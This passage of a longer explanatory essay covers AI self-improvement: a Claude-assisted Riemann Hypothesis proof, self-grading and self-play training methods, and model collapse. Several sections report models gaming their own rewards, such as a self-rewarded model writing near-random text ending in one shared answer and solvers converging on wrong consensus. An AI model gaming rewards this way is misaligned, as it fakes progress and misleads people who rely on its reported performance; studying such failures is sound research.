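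The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the proof within a day of its release. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as saying they ran several independent checkers. Two of these checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. Other tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Mathlib.

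With a reliable checker, Claude could also improve the proof. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines. Claude wrote all the code, and the people gave directions and suggestions. According to ITHome, volunteers had removed only about 8% of the original by deleting unused parts, and their version wouldn't run. Sernau and Claude instead expanded the definitions into one long argument, simplified it, and condensed it again. They also replaced some parts with new reasoning.

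The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful machine, while an ordinary computer can build the short version in one or two hours. The short version proves the same theorems, so it is a clear improvement in length and speed, and it needed no new facts about the world. It is over 200 times shorter, which illustrates DaemonicSigil's reply to the Kolmogorov argument.

### How closed was the system?

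| | Schaul's imagined system | The 2026 proof |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Chosen by the designer | Chosen by people |
| Mathematical background | A collection of statements | Human texts and Mathlib |
| Choice of approach | The agent | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude |
| Check on each step | A proof checker | Lean |
| Input after the start | None | Alpöge's guidance and other new mathematics |

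The last row shows the most important difference. Schaul allows his agent to begin with a great deal of knowledge, so Claude's training on human mathematics wouldn't by itself break his rules, but Alpöge's guidance during the search would. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

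But Alpöge's suggestions helped by narrowing the search for an answer that the axioms already settled, rather than by supplying new evidence as a weather station does. They could still have been indispensable, because trying every possible proof would work in principle but could never be finished in practice. Even a proof only 1,000 characters long, in an alphabet of 50 symbols, is one of about 10^1,699 possible strings, and the actual proof is far longer.

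An earlier result suggests that Claude sometimes needs much less guidance. Anthropic describes work on the zeta function in which the person mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Claude had other instances of itself review the proofs, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. These instances also downloaded 54 research papers to see whether anyone had already found it. Even this project needed outside information, because a proof can show that a theorem follows from the axioms but not whether someone has already published it.

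The proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore shows that major discoveries do not always need new evidence about the world. It also removes one doubt about Schaul's example. Before November 2026, nobody knew whether the hypothesis could be proved from the usual axioms, so an agent in a closed system might have searched forever. Nobody has shown, however, that an agent could find a proof without people to guide it.

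Mathematicians want to understand a proof as well as know that it is correct. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was excited by the result but less happy that an AI had produced the proof, which nobody fully understands yet. Lean accepted the original 17 million lines, almost all of which had no comments. Sernau's team also produced a more readable version of about 300,000 lines because people wanted to follow the argument.

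Schaul's scoring system would not have rewarded that work, because it gives points only for new proofs of statements in the original collection. Once the agent had proved all of those it could, its score would stop rising. If the designer also gave points for statements that the agent invented, it could earn them forever by proving that 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on, because a proof checker can decide whether a theorem is true but not whether it is worth proving.

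Schaul acknowledges that most of the difficulty of getting good feedback is absent in mathematics. Lean can check a proof that no person has read, but no comparable program exists for deciding whether an essay is insightful or advice is sound.

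## Language models that grade and set their own work

A language model can judge its own answers even where no proof checker or rulebook can. This can be useful even though the model is grading itself, because judging an answer can be easier than producing one. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. A model that judges better than it writes could write many answers, keep the ones it approves and train on those.

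### The generation-verification gap

Suppose a model answers 40% of some maths problems correctly. It then checks its own answers, and the check passes 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, the model keeps 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the kept answers are right. Training on them should make the model better.

Now suppose the check passes 50% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, perhaps because the wrong ones sound more confident. The model keeps 20 right answers and 42 wrong ones. Only 32% of the kept answers are right, and training on them would make the model worse.

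Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this change in quality the generation-verification gap. Let *J*(*f*) be the average quality of the answers that a model *f* writes, and let *f*[*g*] stand for the same answers after a verifier *g* has filtered or reweighted them. Then

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*g*]) − *J*(*f*).

The gap is 24 percentage points in the first case and about −8 in the second. When *f* and *g* are the same model, the gap measures how much the model can gain by grading itself, before any losses in training.

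A model that is already 99% right can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. In the first case, the relative gap is 24/60, or 0.4.

The sign of the gap depends only on whether the check passes right answers more often than wrong ones. Filtering multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by

(pass rate for right answers) / (pass rate for wrong answers),

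which is 80/30 in the first case. A much stricter check that passed 8% and 3% would give the same 64%, although the model would have to write ten times as many answers to keep the same number.

### Why the gains stop

If those pass rates never changed, the model could repeat the process and reach 83% correct after two rounds and 93% after three. But some wrong answers look as good to the model as right ones. Suppose 15 of the original 60 wrong answers are like this, and the check passes 80% of them but only 13.3% of the other 45. It still passes 30% of wrong answers overall. Suppose also that after each round the model produces exactly the same mix of answers as it kept.

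| Round | Right | Errors the check can catch | Errors it can't catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| 1 | 64% | 12% | 24% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 2.2% | 26.7% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 0.4% | 27.2% |

The first round raises accuracy by 24 points, the second by about 7 and the third by just over 1. Accuracy cannot pass 72.7%, because the check leaves the ratio of right answers to errors it cannot catch at 40 to 15. The model also ends up making those errors almost twice as often as it did at the start.

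Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They tested Qwen, Llama and Yi models with half a billion to 72 billion weights. A model wrote 128 answers to each problem and checked each answer once, for example by labelling it correct or incorrect, or by reasoning about it and scoring it from 1 to 10. The researchers used the true answers to measure the results and to choose how strict the filter should be.

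On maths problems, the smallest models had no positive gap with nearly every kind of check, even though they solved some of the problems. Larger models did gain, and with some checks the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining. But when four Qwen models were trained repeatedly on their own approved answers, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds. It shrank about as fast in the model with 72 billion weights as in the one with 7 billion.

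Some of the apparent progress in maths came from better formatting. After the first round, two of the models improved by more than the gap could explain, because they had learned to put their answers in the format the scoring program expected.

The models also lost variety. Song and colleagues found that after several rounds a model was more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many, possibly because the check rejects rare but correct answers. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts, and its check approves 50% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. At first, the model has a 96% chance of finding the right answer at least once in 64 attempts. After three rounds of training on approved answers, it succeeds in 1.3% of attempts, and its chance over 64 attempts falls to 56%.

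Combining different checks helped a little. For the largest Qwen-2 model, the best single check gave a gap of 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed three checks raised it to 3.7. The checks caught partly different errors.

### When checking is no easier

Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. On trivia questions, checking their own answers improved models' accuracy by less than one point at every size Song and colleagues tested. The largest Qwen-2 model got 41% right, and checking added less than 0.3 points. A model that never learned a fact has little more information when it checks an answer than when it writes one.

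A model may be unable to check its answers even when checking is easier in principle than solving. Only the largest models could improve their sudoku answers, even on four-by-four puzzles. The largest Qwen-2 model went from 9% to 26%, but the smaller ones gained almost nothing.

Newer evidence complicates the result for trivia. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on invented facts, such as that something called Hoibalbali cures a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a true statement before they could produce the answer. Later training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap for some real share prices and basketball scores, depending on how much text about them was probably available.

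The two results are compatible. Davidson and colleagues mostly tested whether models could tell true statements from false ones that the researchers had supplied. A model that grades itself has a harder task, because it has to reject wrong answers that were plausible enough for it to generate.

Davidson and colleagues then changed some of the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models began to give the new answers but still accepted the old ones as correct. If such a model graded its own work, it would approve some out-of-date answers, and its check would not reveal that the facts had changed.

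### Majority vote

A model can also grade itself without a separate check, by answering a question many times and treating the most common answer as correct. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues used this vote as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever is rewarded. A model with 7 billion weights wrote 32 solutions to each maths problem. Each solution that reached the most common answer earned one point, and the others earned nothing.

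Suppose 13 of the 32 solutions reach the right answer, 12, and the other 19 are spread across many wrong answers. The vote picks 12 even though most of the solutions are wrong, so training reinforces the right answer. But if 15 solutions make the same mistake and answer 18, the vote picks 18 and training reinforces the mistake. This fits the objection's third premise, that knowledge cannot reveal its own errors, because a vote can't expose a mistake that produces the most common answer.

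The researchers trained the model separately on three collections of problems and tested it on competition problems from other sources. In all three cases, its peak accuracy was about double that of the original model. With two of the collections, it did about as well as a model rewarded for matching the true answers.

The third collection was harder and had 17,398 problems. The self-graded model at first kept pace with the model trained with true answers. Its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps, at about three-quarters of the level that training with true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed.

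The reward rose sharply at the same time, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. All thirty-two answers matched, so each earned a full point. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the reward encourages this because it measures whether answers are consistent, not whether they are true. Eurisko's heuristic H59 had exploited a similar shortcut by adding its own name to other heuristics' discoveries.

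A small amount of outside information, the true answers to 1% of the problems (about 174), was enough to avoid the collapse because it showed when accuracy had peaked and training should stop. Training was also much more stable, and about as effective, when a fixed copy of the original model supplied the answers for the vote, since the model being trained could no longer change its own answer key. Using only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, and the researchers could identify these by how strongly the original model's solutions agreed.

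When the model instead trained on the 30 problems of a single exam, its accuracy stayed high. Once it settled on one answer to each problem, every solution earned the same reward, so the rewards could no longer improve it.

### Models that set their own problems

Shafayat and colleagues' model still needed people to supply the problems. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system in which one language model both proposes programming tasks and solves them. "Zero data" means people supply no tasks or answers for this stage of training, but the model has already learned from a huge amount of human writing and code.

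Each task involves a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one. In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input 3 and has to work out the output, 7. In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output 7 and has to find the input. In an induction task, it sees a short description and several input-output pairs, such as 3 and 7 or 5 and 11, and has to write the program.

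Before a task enters the training pool, the system runs the proposed program in Python to check that it is valid, is safe to run and always gives the same output. Running the program also supplies the true output, so the right answer doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

R-Zero, another system from 2025, has no such checker. As Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, describe it, one copy of a model asks maths questions and another answers each question several times. The most common answer becomes the official one. If a share *p* of the answers agree with it, the questioner earns

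1 − 2|*p* − ½|,

minus a penalty for asking questions similar to others in the same batch. The questioner therefore earns 1 if half the answers agree, but only 0.2 if nine out of ten do. The solver then trains on questions for which *p* is close to one half, and it earns a point for each answer that matches the official one.

This keeps the questions from being too easy or too hard. But it also selects questions on which half the attempts disagree with the answer chosen by vote, so that answer is less trustworthy than it would be on easier questions.

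*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Zero as ungrounded self-play and Absolute Zero as self-play that is grounded but limited to code. Its method keeps R-Zero's loop but adds some human-written examples to guide the questions.

Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a model with 4 billion weights. The model's accuracy on maths problems it hadn't trained on peaked at 43% in round 4 and fell to 29% by round 15. Over the same rounds, the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75% to 56%, and the number of different correct ways it found to solve each problem fell by about half.

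*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Absolute Zero's proposer tends to produce trivial programs that only return their input. Python, like a proof checker, can confirm that the result is correct but not that the exercise is worth doing.

### Filtering problems or grading answers

Absolute Zero uses Python both to reject unusable problems and to grade answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two jobs in *Survive or Collapse* to find out which keeps training stable. Their model, which had 4 billion weights, proposed Python programs and predicted what the programs would print.

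With the filter on, a program entered the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With it off, any task the system could read entered the pool.

The solver wrote 16 answers to each task. In some runs, an answer earned a point if it matched the program's real output. In others, its reward was the share of the 16 answers that agreed with it, so an answer that appeared 12 times earned 0.75.

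The proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed more often. One version of the reward compared the solver's answers with the real output, and the other compared them with the output the proposer had claimed.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a toy language of 15 simple operations, such as adding two numbers or taking the larger one. Every valid expression in the language produces exactly one whole number, and the model couldn't have seen the language before.

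| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python accuracy | Toy-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Real output | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Real output | 0.6% | 58% |
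| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

The model reached 67% on Python with the filter on, even when neither reward used the real output. Without the filter, the model ended up far worse than it started, even when Python graded every answer.

In one of the two kinds of collapse, the solver was rewarded for agreement, and its answers converged on a consensus unrelated to what the programs printed. Within about 200 steps, it was earning nearly the maximum reward while getting almost everything wrong. This also happened in the toy language, so quirks of Python can't be the whole cause.

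When solvers were rewarded for predicting the real output, ambiguous tasks caused the problem. Some Python programs print a collection of items in an order that can change between runs, so no prediction is reliably correct. Without the filter, the pool filled with such programs, and the model no longer learned anything useful from the rewards. In the toy language, where valid expressions can't be ambiguous, solvers rewarded this way stayed close to their starting accuracy.

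For each proposed task, the filter gives the model at most one bit of information, whether the task is usable. It doesn't reveal what the program prints. Outside correction can therefore help a great deal even if it only rules out bad questions and never grades an answer.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability, whatever the reward. This is probably too general, because Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed when it rewarded itself for agreement, even though it trained on human-written problems with definite answers. Pu and colleagues also set the penalty for drifting from the original model ten times as high, which may have helped.

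#### When better information made things worse

When there was no filter and the solver was rewarded for agreement, training collapsed faster if the proposer's reward used the real output than if it used the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this result, the most surprising one, the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that a better-informed proposer writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver to reach a consensus, whether or not that consensus is correct.

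The evidence for this explanation is limited. Elsewhere, Pu and colleagues say that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which doesn't fit well with the idea that clean tasks speed up the collapse. Also, in the toy language, the solver with the better-informed proposer ended at 38%, compared with 18% for the other solver. But the result shows that adding accurate information to one part of a system doesn't always make the whole system more accurate.

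#### How strict the filter has to be

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the faulty programs through the filter, with both rewards based on the model's own outputs. At a share of 5%, the solver's reward during training became a much less accurate guide to how often the solver was right, but its test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at a share of 20%, but dropped to 0.4% at 40%.

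A broader test, which averaged over several kinds of task, did not show the collapse at 40%. The model scored 33%, slightly above its 31% before training. A self-modifying agent that used this average to decide which edits to accept would have approved a model that could no longer do the task it had been practising.

In another run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then began to admit 5% of the faulty programs. After 500 steps, accuracy was 48%, compared with 69% under the strict filter. Admitting 5% from the start had done almost no harm, so the exact thresholds may depend on chance or timing.

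Even with the strict filter, the model stopped improving after about 440 steps. It learned quickly for about the first 160, then more slowly as it reused old problems. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs were entering the pool. Admitting faulty programs didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

### Essays, advice and other work without an answer key

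A Python program can't grade open-ended writing such as a wedding speech, and neither can a majority vote among answers, since two good speeches rarely use the same words. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but such judges are easy to mislead.

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 150 comparisons in which the length, formatting or tone of an answer might distract from its quality. The models chose the better answer between 36% and 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With written criteria for what made an answer good, they scored between 64% and 84%. Much of their difficulty seems to have come from lacking a clear standard rather than being unable to apply one.

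#### G-Zero

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to do without a judge in *G-Zero*. A proposer writes a request and a short hint for answering it, and a generator answers the request twice, with and without the hint. If the request is for a wedding speech, the hint might be to build it around one story about the couple.

The system then measures how much the hint changes the generator's view of its first answer. For each token of that answer, it calculates

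log *P*(token without the hint) − log *P*(token with the hint),

and takes the average, which Huang and colleagues call Hint-δ. If the average log probability is −0.90 without the hint and −0.95 with it, Hint-δ is 0.05. The proposer earns more for a higher value, because a hint that makes the first answer look unlikely may have supplied something the generator was missing. The generator then trains to prefer the answer it wrote with the hint.

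Hint-δ measures change, which isn't always improvement. A hint to write the whole speech in rhyme would also make the first answer unlikely, whether or not the guests would enjoy the result. Huang and colleagues prove that a simplified version of G-Zero works, but their proof assumes, among other conditions, that the answers written with hints are reliably better, which is what a judge would normally check.

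Their system also uses some standards that people wrote. It discards the half of the examples with the highest Hint-δ, highly repetitive answers, and answers more than 2.5 times as long as the version without the hint.

After two rounds, the average score over seven measures rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for a Qwen model and from 42.77 to 43.90 for a Llama model, both with 8 billion weights. The final scores came from outside tests, which used maths competition problems with known answers, checked whether replies followed specific instructions, and had a much larger model compare replies with GPT-4 Turbo's.

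G-Zero is therefore evidence that a model can train on its own signals and improve by a standard it didn't set. But the gains averaged only between one and two points and were uneven. The Qwen model improved from 7% to 12% on one maths competition, while its conversation score ended slightly lower than before training.

#### J-Zero

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge alongside a challenger, which sets difficult tasks, and a solver, which answers them. The judge scores the answers. A fixed judge would eventually be unable to tell good answers apart, so J-Zero keeps training it on pairs of answers in which one should be better than the other.

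In some pairs, the solver's answer should beat the challenger's, because only the solver has been trained to answer. In others, an answer the models built by dividing the task into smaller parts should beat one the solver wrote in a single attempt. The judge's scores don't determine which answer counts as better, so it can't simply reinforce its own judgments.

Chu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to check these assumptions. In the first kind of pair, it preferred the solver's answer 88% of the time at the start and about 66% later. In the second kind, it preferred the divided answer only 21% of the time in the first round. That figure stayed below half until the fourth round, then rose to between 70% and 80%. By Claude's assessment, one of the judge's two sources of training was mostly wrong for the first three rounds.

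J-Zero kept improving for ten rounds, whereas R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two in the same tests. With a 4-billion-parameter model, J-Zero's average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones.

A version with a frozen judge scored 52.7 and 16.4. Training the judge therefore accounted for 1.7 of the 9.5 points gained on checkable tasks and 4.4 of the 11.2 gained on open-ended ones. J-Zero could make most of the improvement with its starting judge, a model that other researchers had already trained to recognise good answers, so the label "zero data" again leaves out a large contribution from outside.

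Outside tests provided the final scores and also determined when training stopped. Chu and colleagues ended training for each method when its average score on either group of tests began to fall, and used the version from just before the decline. An agent without those tests would have needed another way to recognise its best version.

The results also depend on how researchers run the comparisons. Huang and colleagues found that R-Zero lowered the Qwen model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of conversational ability, from 8.9 to 8.0. But when Chu and colleagues tested R-Zero on the same base model, it raised the score from 12.9 to 18.4, almost exactly as much as G-Zero did.

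### Measuring what is left to learn

Two 2026 papers try to explain why these loops stall. Both use the term "learnable information gain" but measure different things. Liu and colleagues argue that a loop can keep producing new data without giving the model more to learn from it. They measured the data's epiplexity, or learnable structure.

Liu and colleagues used the same three kinds of programming task as Absolute Zero. Induction tasks contained much more learnable structure than the other two kinds. As the model studying the data became larger, the amount it could learn first rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to larger models memorising the examples. Over several rounds of self-play, the amount of learnable structure fluctuated sharply instead of rising.

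These experiments measured the training data rather than scores on an outside test. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that learnable structure can't replace accuracy as a measure, because some of it may be useless for the task.

They also argue that a closed loop is limited by the information already in the system, so the system should look for new sources. The limit is real, but AlphaZero shows that a system can improve a great deal before reaching it. Their experiments show that some loops stop producing useful data, but not that the model has worked out everything it could from the information it already has.

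Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure that compares one round with the next. They train a small language model on the questions and answers from the previous round, then test how well it predicts the new ones. The gain is

*C*ₜ = average prediction error on round *t* − average prediction error on round *t* − 1.

If the small model's average error is 1.2 on the old data and 1.5 on the new, the gain is 0.3. If the new error is also 1.2, the new round has probably added very little. The system stops training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. It also gives more weight to examples that the small model predicts poorly.

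Random text would score highly on this measure, as it would on the reward that Cowsik and colleagues rejected, so a high score alone doesn't show that the new data is useful or correct. Wang and colleagues' measure is better for detecting when a loop has started to repeat itself.

In all six methods the researchers studied, including R-Zero and Absolute Zero, the gain fell below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Applying the stopping rule to those runs raised their average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a percentage point below what the researchers could have achieved by using the test answers to choose the best version. The rule needed no correct answers, unlike the method Shafayat and colleagues used to find the stopping point.

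Wang and colleagues measured final performance on ten outside tests of maths and general reasoning. For a model with 4 billion weights, the average rose from 36.3% to 47.4%, compared with 43.2% for R-Zero. Once the model's own data had little new left in it, they added examples from outside the loop, and the average on the seven maths tests rose from 53.6% to 55.7%.

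## Training on one's own output and the need for outside data

Several language models that trained on their own answers improved for a few rounds and then declined, and adding outside examples sometimes helped. Critics often blame the decline on model collapse. How much fresh outside data a self-improving agent needs depends on what happens to the old data, how the agent checks its output, and whether the world it is learning about keeps changing, though some critics conclude that it will always need some.

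### How a rare case disappears

Suppose the owner of the sorting program wants realistic test lists and uses a small model to make up customer names. The model learned from ten real names, one of which begins with Ö, so it gives a new name a 10% probability of starting with Ö. It writes ten new names, and the next model learns only from those.

The chance that none of the ten names begins with Ö is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If that happens, the next model gives Ö a probability of zero. It will never generate such a name, so no later model will be trained on one. If two of the ten names begin with Ö, its share rises to 20%, but the next two rounds might take it back to 10% and then to zero, where it would stay.

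Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, works out how fast variety disappears. One measure of variety is the chance that two names picked at random differ in whether they begin with Ö, which starts at 0.18. If each model learns from *N* names, the expected variety shrinks every round by a factor of

1 − 1/*N*.

With ten names a round, it falls to about 0.02 after 20 rounds. Eventually either no names begin with Ö, which happens in nine runs out of ten, or all of them do. The outcome depends on chance, so neither result is an improvement.

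Larger samples slow the loss. With 1,000 names a round, expected variety falls by 0.1% each time. If the sample starts at 10 and doubles every round, about 81% of the variety survives on average, however long the process continues.

### The 2024 experiments and what followed

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to model collapse with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. According to *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), they trained five to ten generations of models, each entirely on the previous model's output, and studied how rare kinds of output disappear.

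In that design, each new batch of data replaced the old one. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that if researchers instead keep the original data and add the generated data to it, the models still get somewhat worse, but only up to a limit. In the example, later models would always see the one real name that begins with Ö, so Ö could become rarer but never vanish.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves a limit on this error for a simple model that estimates the average and spread of bell-shaped data. If the model keeps its real data and adds only its own output, the expected squared error of its estimated average never exceeds twice the starting value. In the paper's simulation, the error rose by 74% and levelled off.

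Researchers in 2026 still disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, count it as collapsed only if it ends up worse than it started. A model whose accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, when natural data would have taken it to 85%, has therefore collapsed by the first definition but not by the second.

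Papers differ on how easily generated data causes collapse and how much real data prevents it. Zhang and colleagues' paper on introspection in language models treats collapse as a separate obstacle to self-improvement that even a small share of generated data can trigger. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that avoiding it takes more human data than earlier work implied. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies models that make images by gradually removing noise, and finds that one source of error makes them drift even when every round includes fresh real data. But *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* reports that models kept their performance over one to three rounds when 10–20% of the training data was synthetic.

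These results fit the summary in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) that the outcome of repeated training on model output depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the amount of training data changes.

An agent can also miss collapse if it only counts how many of its outputs fall into each category. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained a model on a mix of real pictures of clothes and accessories and the model's own. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the model's pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Random changes to the generated pictures had led the classifier to label other items as bags, and had made the pictures of actual bags less typical.

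### Zenil's narrower claim

The first version of Zenil's paper argued that a model must degenerate if the outside share of its training data shrinks towards zero. People still cite the paper for this impossibility result, but the revised version of September 2026 drops that claim and gives a counterexample. It now claims that matching one's own output is not in itself a step towards improvement.

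Suppose the model gives a name a 2% probability of beginning with Ö, when the true figure is 10%. If it writes an unlimited number of names, exactly 2% of them will begin with Ö. A new model that matches them perfectly will also give Ö a probability of 2%, so the error stays the same. With a limited sample the figure will vary randomly, but it will have no tendency to move towards 10%.

Outside data supplies that pull. Let *α* be the share of real names in a round's training data. With unlimited samples, the new model's estimate is

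new estimate = *α* × truth + (1 − *α*) × old estimate.

If a quarter of the names are real, the estimate rises from 2% to 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. The error falls from eight points to six, which is three-quarters of what it was. Each round multiplies the error by 1 − *α*, so the fraction of the starting error left after *t* rounds is

(1 − *α*₁)(1 − *α*₂) … (1 − *α*ₜ).

| Outside share in each round | Error left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
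|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% |

If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the fraction of the error left after *t* rounds is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... = 1/(*t* + 1). The error therefore approaches zero even though the outside share does too. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The outcomes differ because the sum of the first set of shares grows without limit, whereas the sum of the second never exceeds about 0.64.

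The amount of outside data a model needs can grow even as its share of the training data shrinks. In Zenil's counterexample for limited samples, the model trains on 4 examples, then 9, then 16, while the outside share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4. The number of outside examples therefore rises from 2 to 3 to 4, while the number generated by the model rises from 2 to 6 to 12.

Zenil's formula also assumes that the truth stays the same. An agent in a changing world needs a steady share of outside data. Suppose a model starts out right, but the true share of names with Ö then rises by 0.1 points every round. If the model always gets 10% of its data from outside, it will settle about one point behind. If the outside share instead shrinks from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the model gives equal weight to old and new evidence, so after 100 rounds it is about five points behind and the gap is still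 growing.

Even when the formula removes all the error, the model only matches its outside data. If that data is people's chess moves, the model learns to play like people. AlphaZero surpassed human players because it had a different source of correction, the results of its games.

### How much is enough in practice

Turgeman and Tirer reach a stricter conclusion about shrinking shares, because their model pools all the data it has ever received and can't tell which examples are real. If every batch is the same size, the hundredth batch makes up about 1% of the pool. If 1% of that batch is real, it adds real data amounting to only 0.01% of the pool. For the error to disappear, the sum over all rounds of

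(real share of the batch) × (batch's share of the pool)

must grow without limit. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on now fail, because the products shrink roughly as 1/*t*². Any fixed share passes, and so does one that shrinks extremely slowly, such as 1/ln *t*.

But a model can meet this condition and still learn far too slowly to be useful. When less than half of each new batch is generated, halving the expected squared error takes about twice as much data, as with real data alone. When 90% is generated, it takes 32 times as much, and at 99% about 10¹⁵ times. At such high proportions, removing the generated examples would help a great deal if anyone could reliably identify them.

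Turgeman and Tirer also tested an image model that trained repeatedly on small photographs and its own output. Its images became better than at the start with every fixed share of real photographs they tried, but never improved without real photographs. When the model had generated most of the new images, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory for simple bell-shaped data doesn't predict.

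### A verifier in place of new data

Outside information can also reach a model through a verifier. Yi and colleagues trained a small image model on 500 real handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on digits it had produced. Without a verifier, the images became much worse. In other runs, a verifier kept only the most realistic-looking 10% of the images of each digit. The best of these models scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image error, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a model trained directly on 60,000 real images.

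The strongest verifier had trained on those 60,000 images. The image model had not trained on most of them, but some information from them reached it through the verifier's choices. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the gains stopped early or reversed.

Yi and colleagues prove, for a simple statistical model, that repeated filtering moves the model's estimate towards the verifier's. Suppose the true share of names with Ö is 10%, the model starts at 4%, and a slightly mistaken verifier favours names as if the share were 12%. If each round halves the gap between the model and the verifier, the model's estimate goes from 4% to 8%, 10%, 11% and 11.5%. The estimate is correct after two rounds and then gets worse, but an agent that trusted the verifier would count every round as an improvement.

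Yi and colleagues had a small language model summarize news articles, scored its summaries against human-written ones, and kept the best eighth for training. The model improved and then levelled off. Without filtering, it stayed near its starting score. The scoring also relied on outside information, in this case the human-written summaries.

### Perfect agreement and no improvement

Zenil's revised paper includes an experiment that distinguishes agreement with one's own evidence from actual progress. The task was to identify which of 11,250 possible rules produced a string of zeros and ones. These rules included repeating a fixed pattern and combining earlier digits to get the next one. The experiment used 48 of them as targets, 12 from each of four families.

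For each target, three loops started with the same eight true digits and ran for 14 rounds. In each round, a loop added one digit to its evidence and searched for rules that fit. The closed loop added the digit that its current best rule predicted. The second loop added the true digit at a random position, and the third added the true digit at the position where its leading candidate rules disagreed most.

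| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on 64 later digits | Exact rule found | Average rounds to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% | 14.7 |
| The truth, at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% | 7.3 |
| The truth, at a chosen position | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |

If a loop never identified a target, the averages count that target as 15 rounds. All three loops always agreed fully with the evidence they had accepted, so agreement couldn't distinguish the loop that was learning from the one that wasn't. The closed loop finished close to the 50% that a coin toss would give.

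Telling 11,250 rules apart takes about 13.5 bits of information, and eight digits supply at most eight bits. Even if those digits divided the rules evenly, about 44 rules would still fit them. The closed loop had no way to tell which of these was correct, however long it ran, because that required more data from outside.

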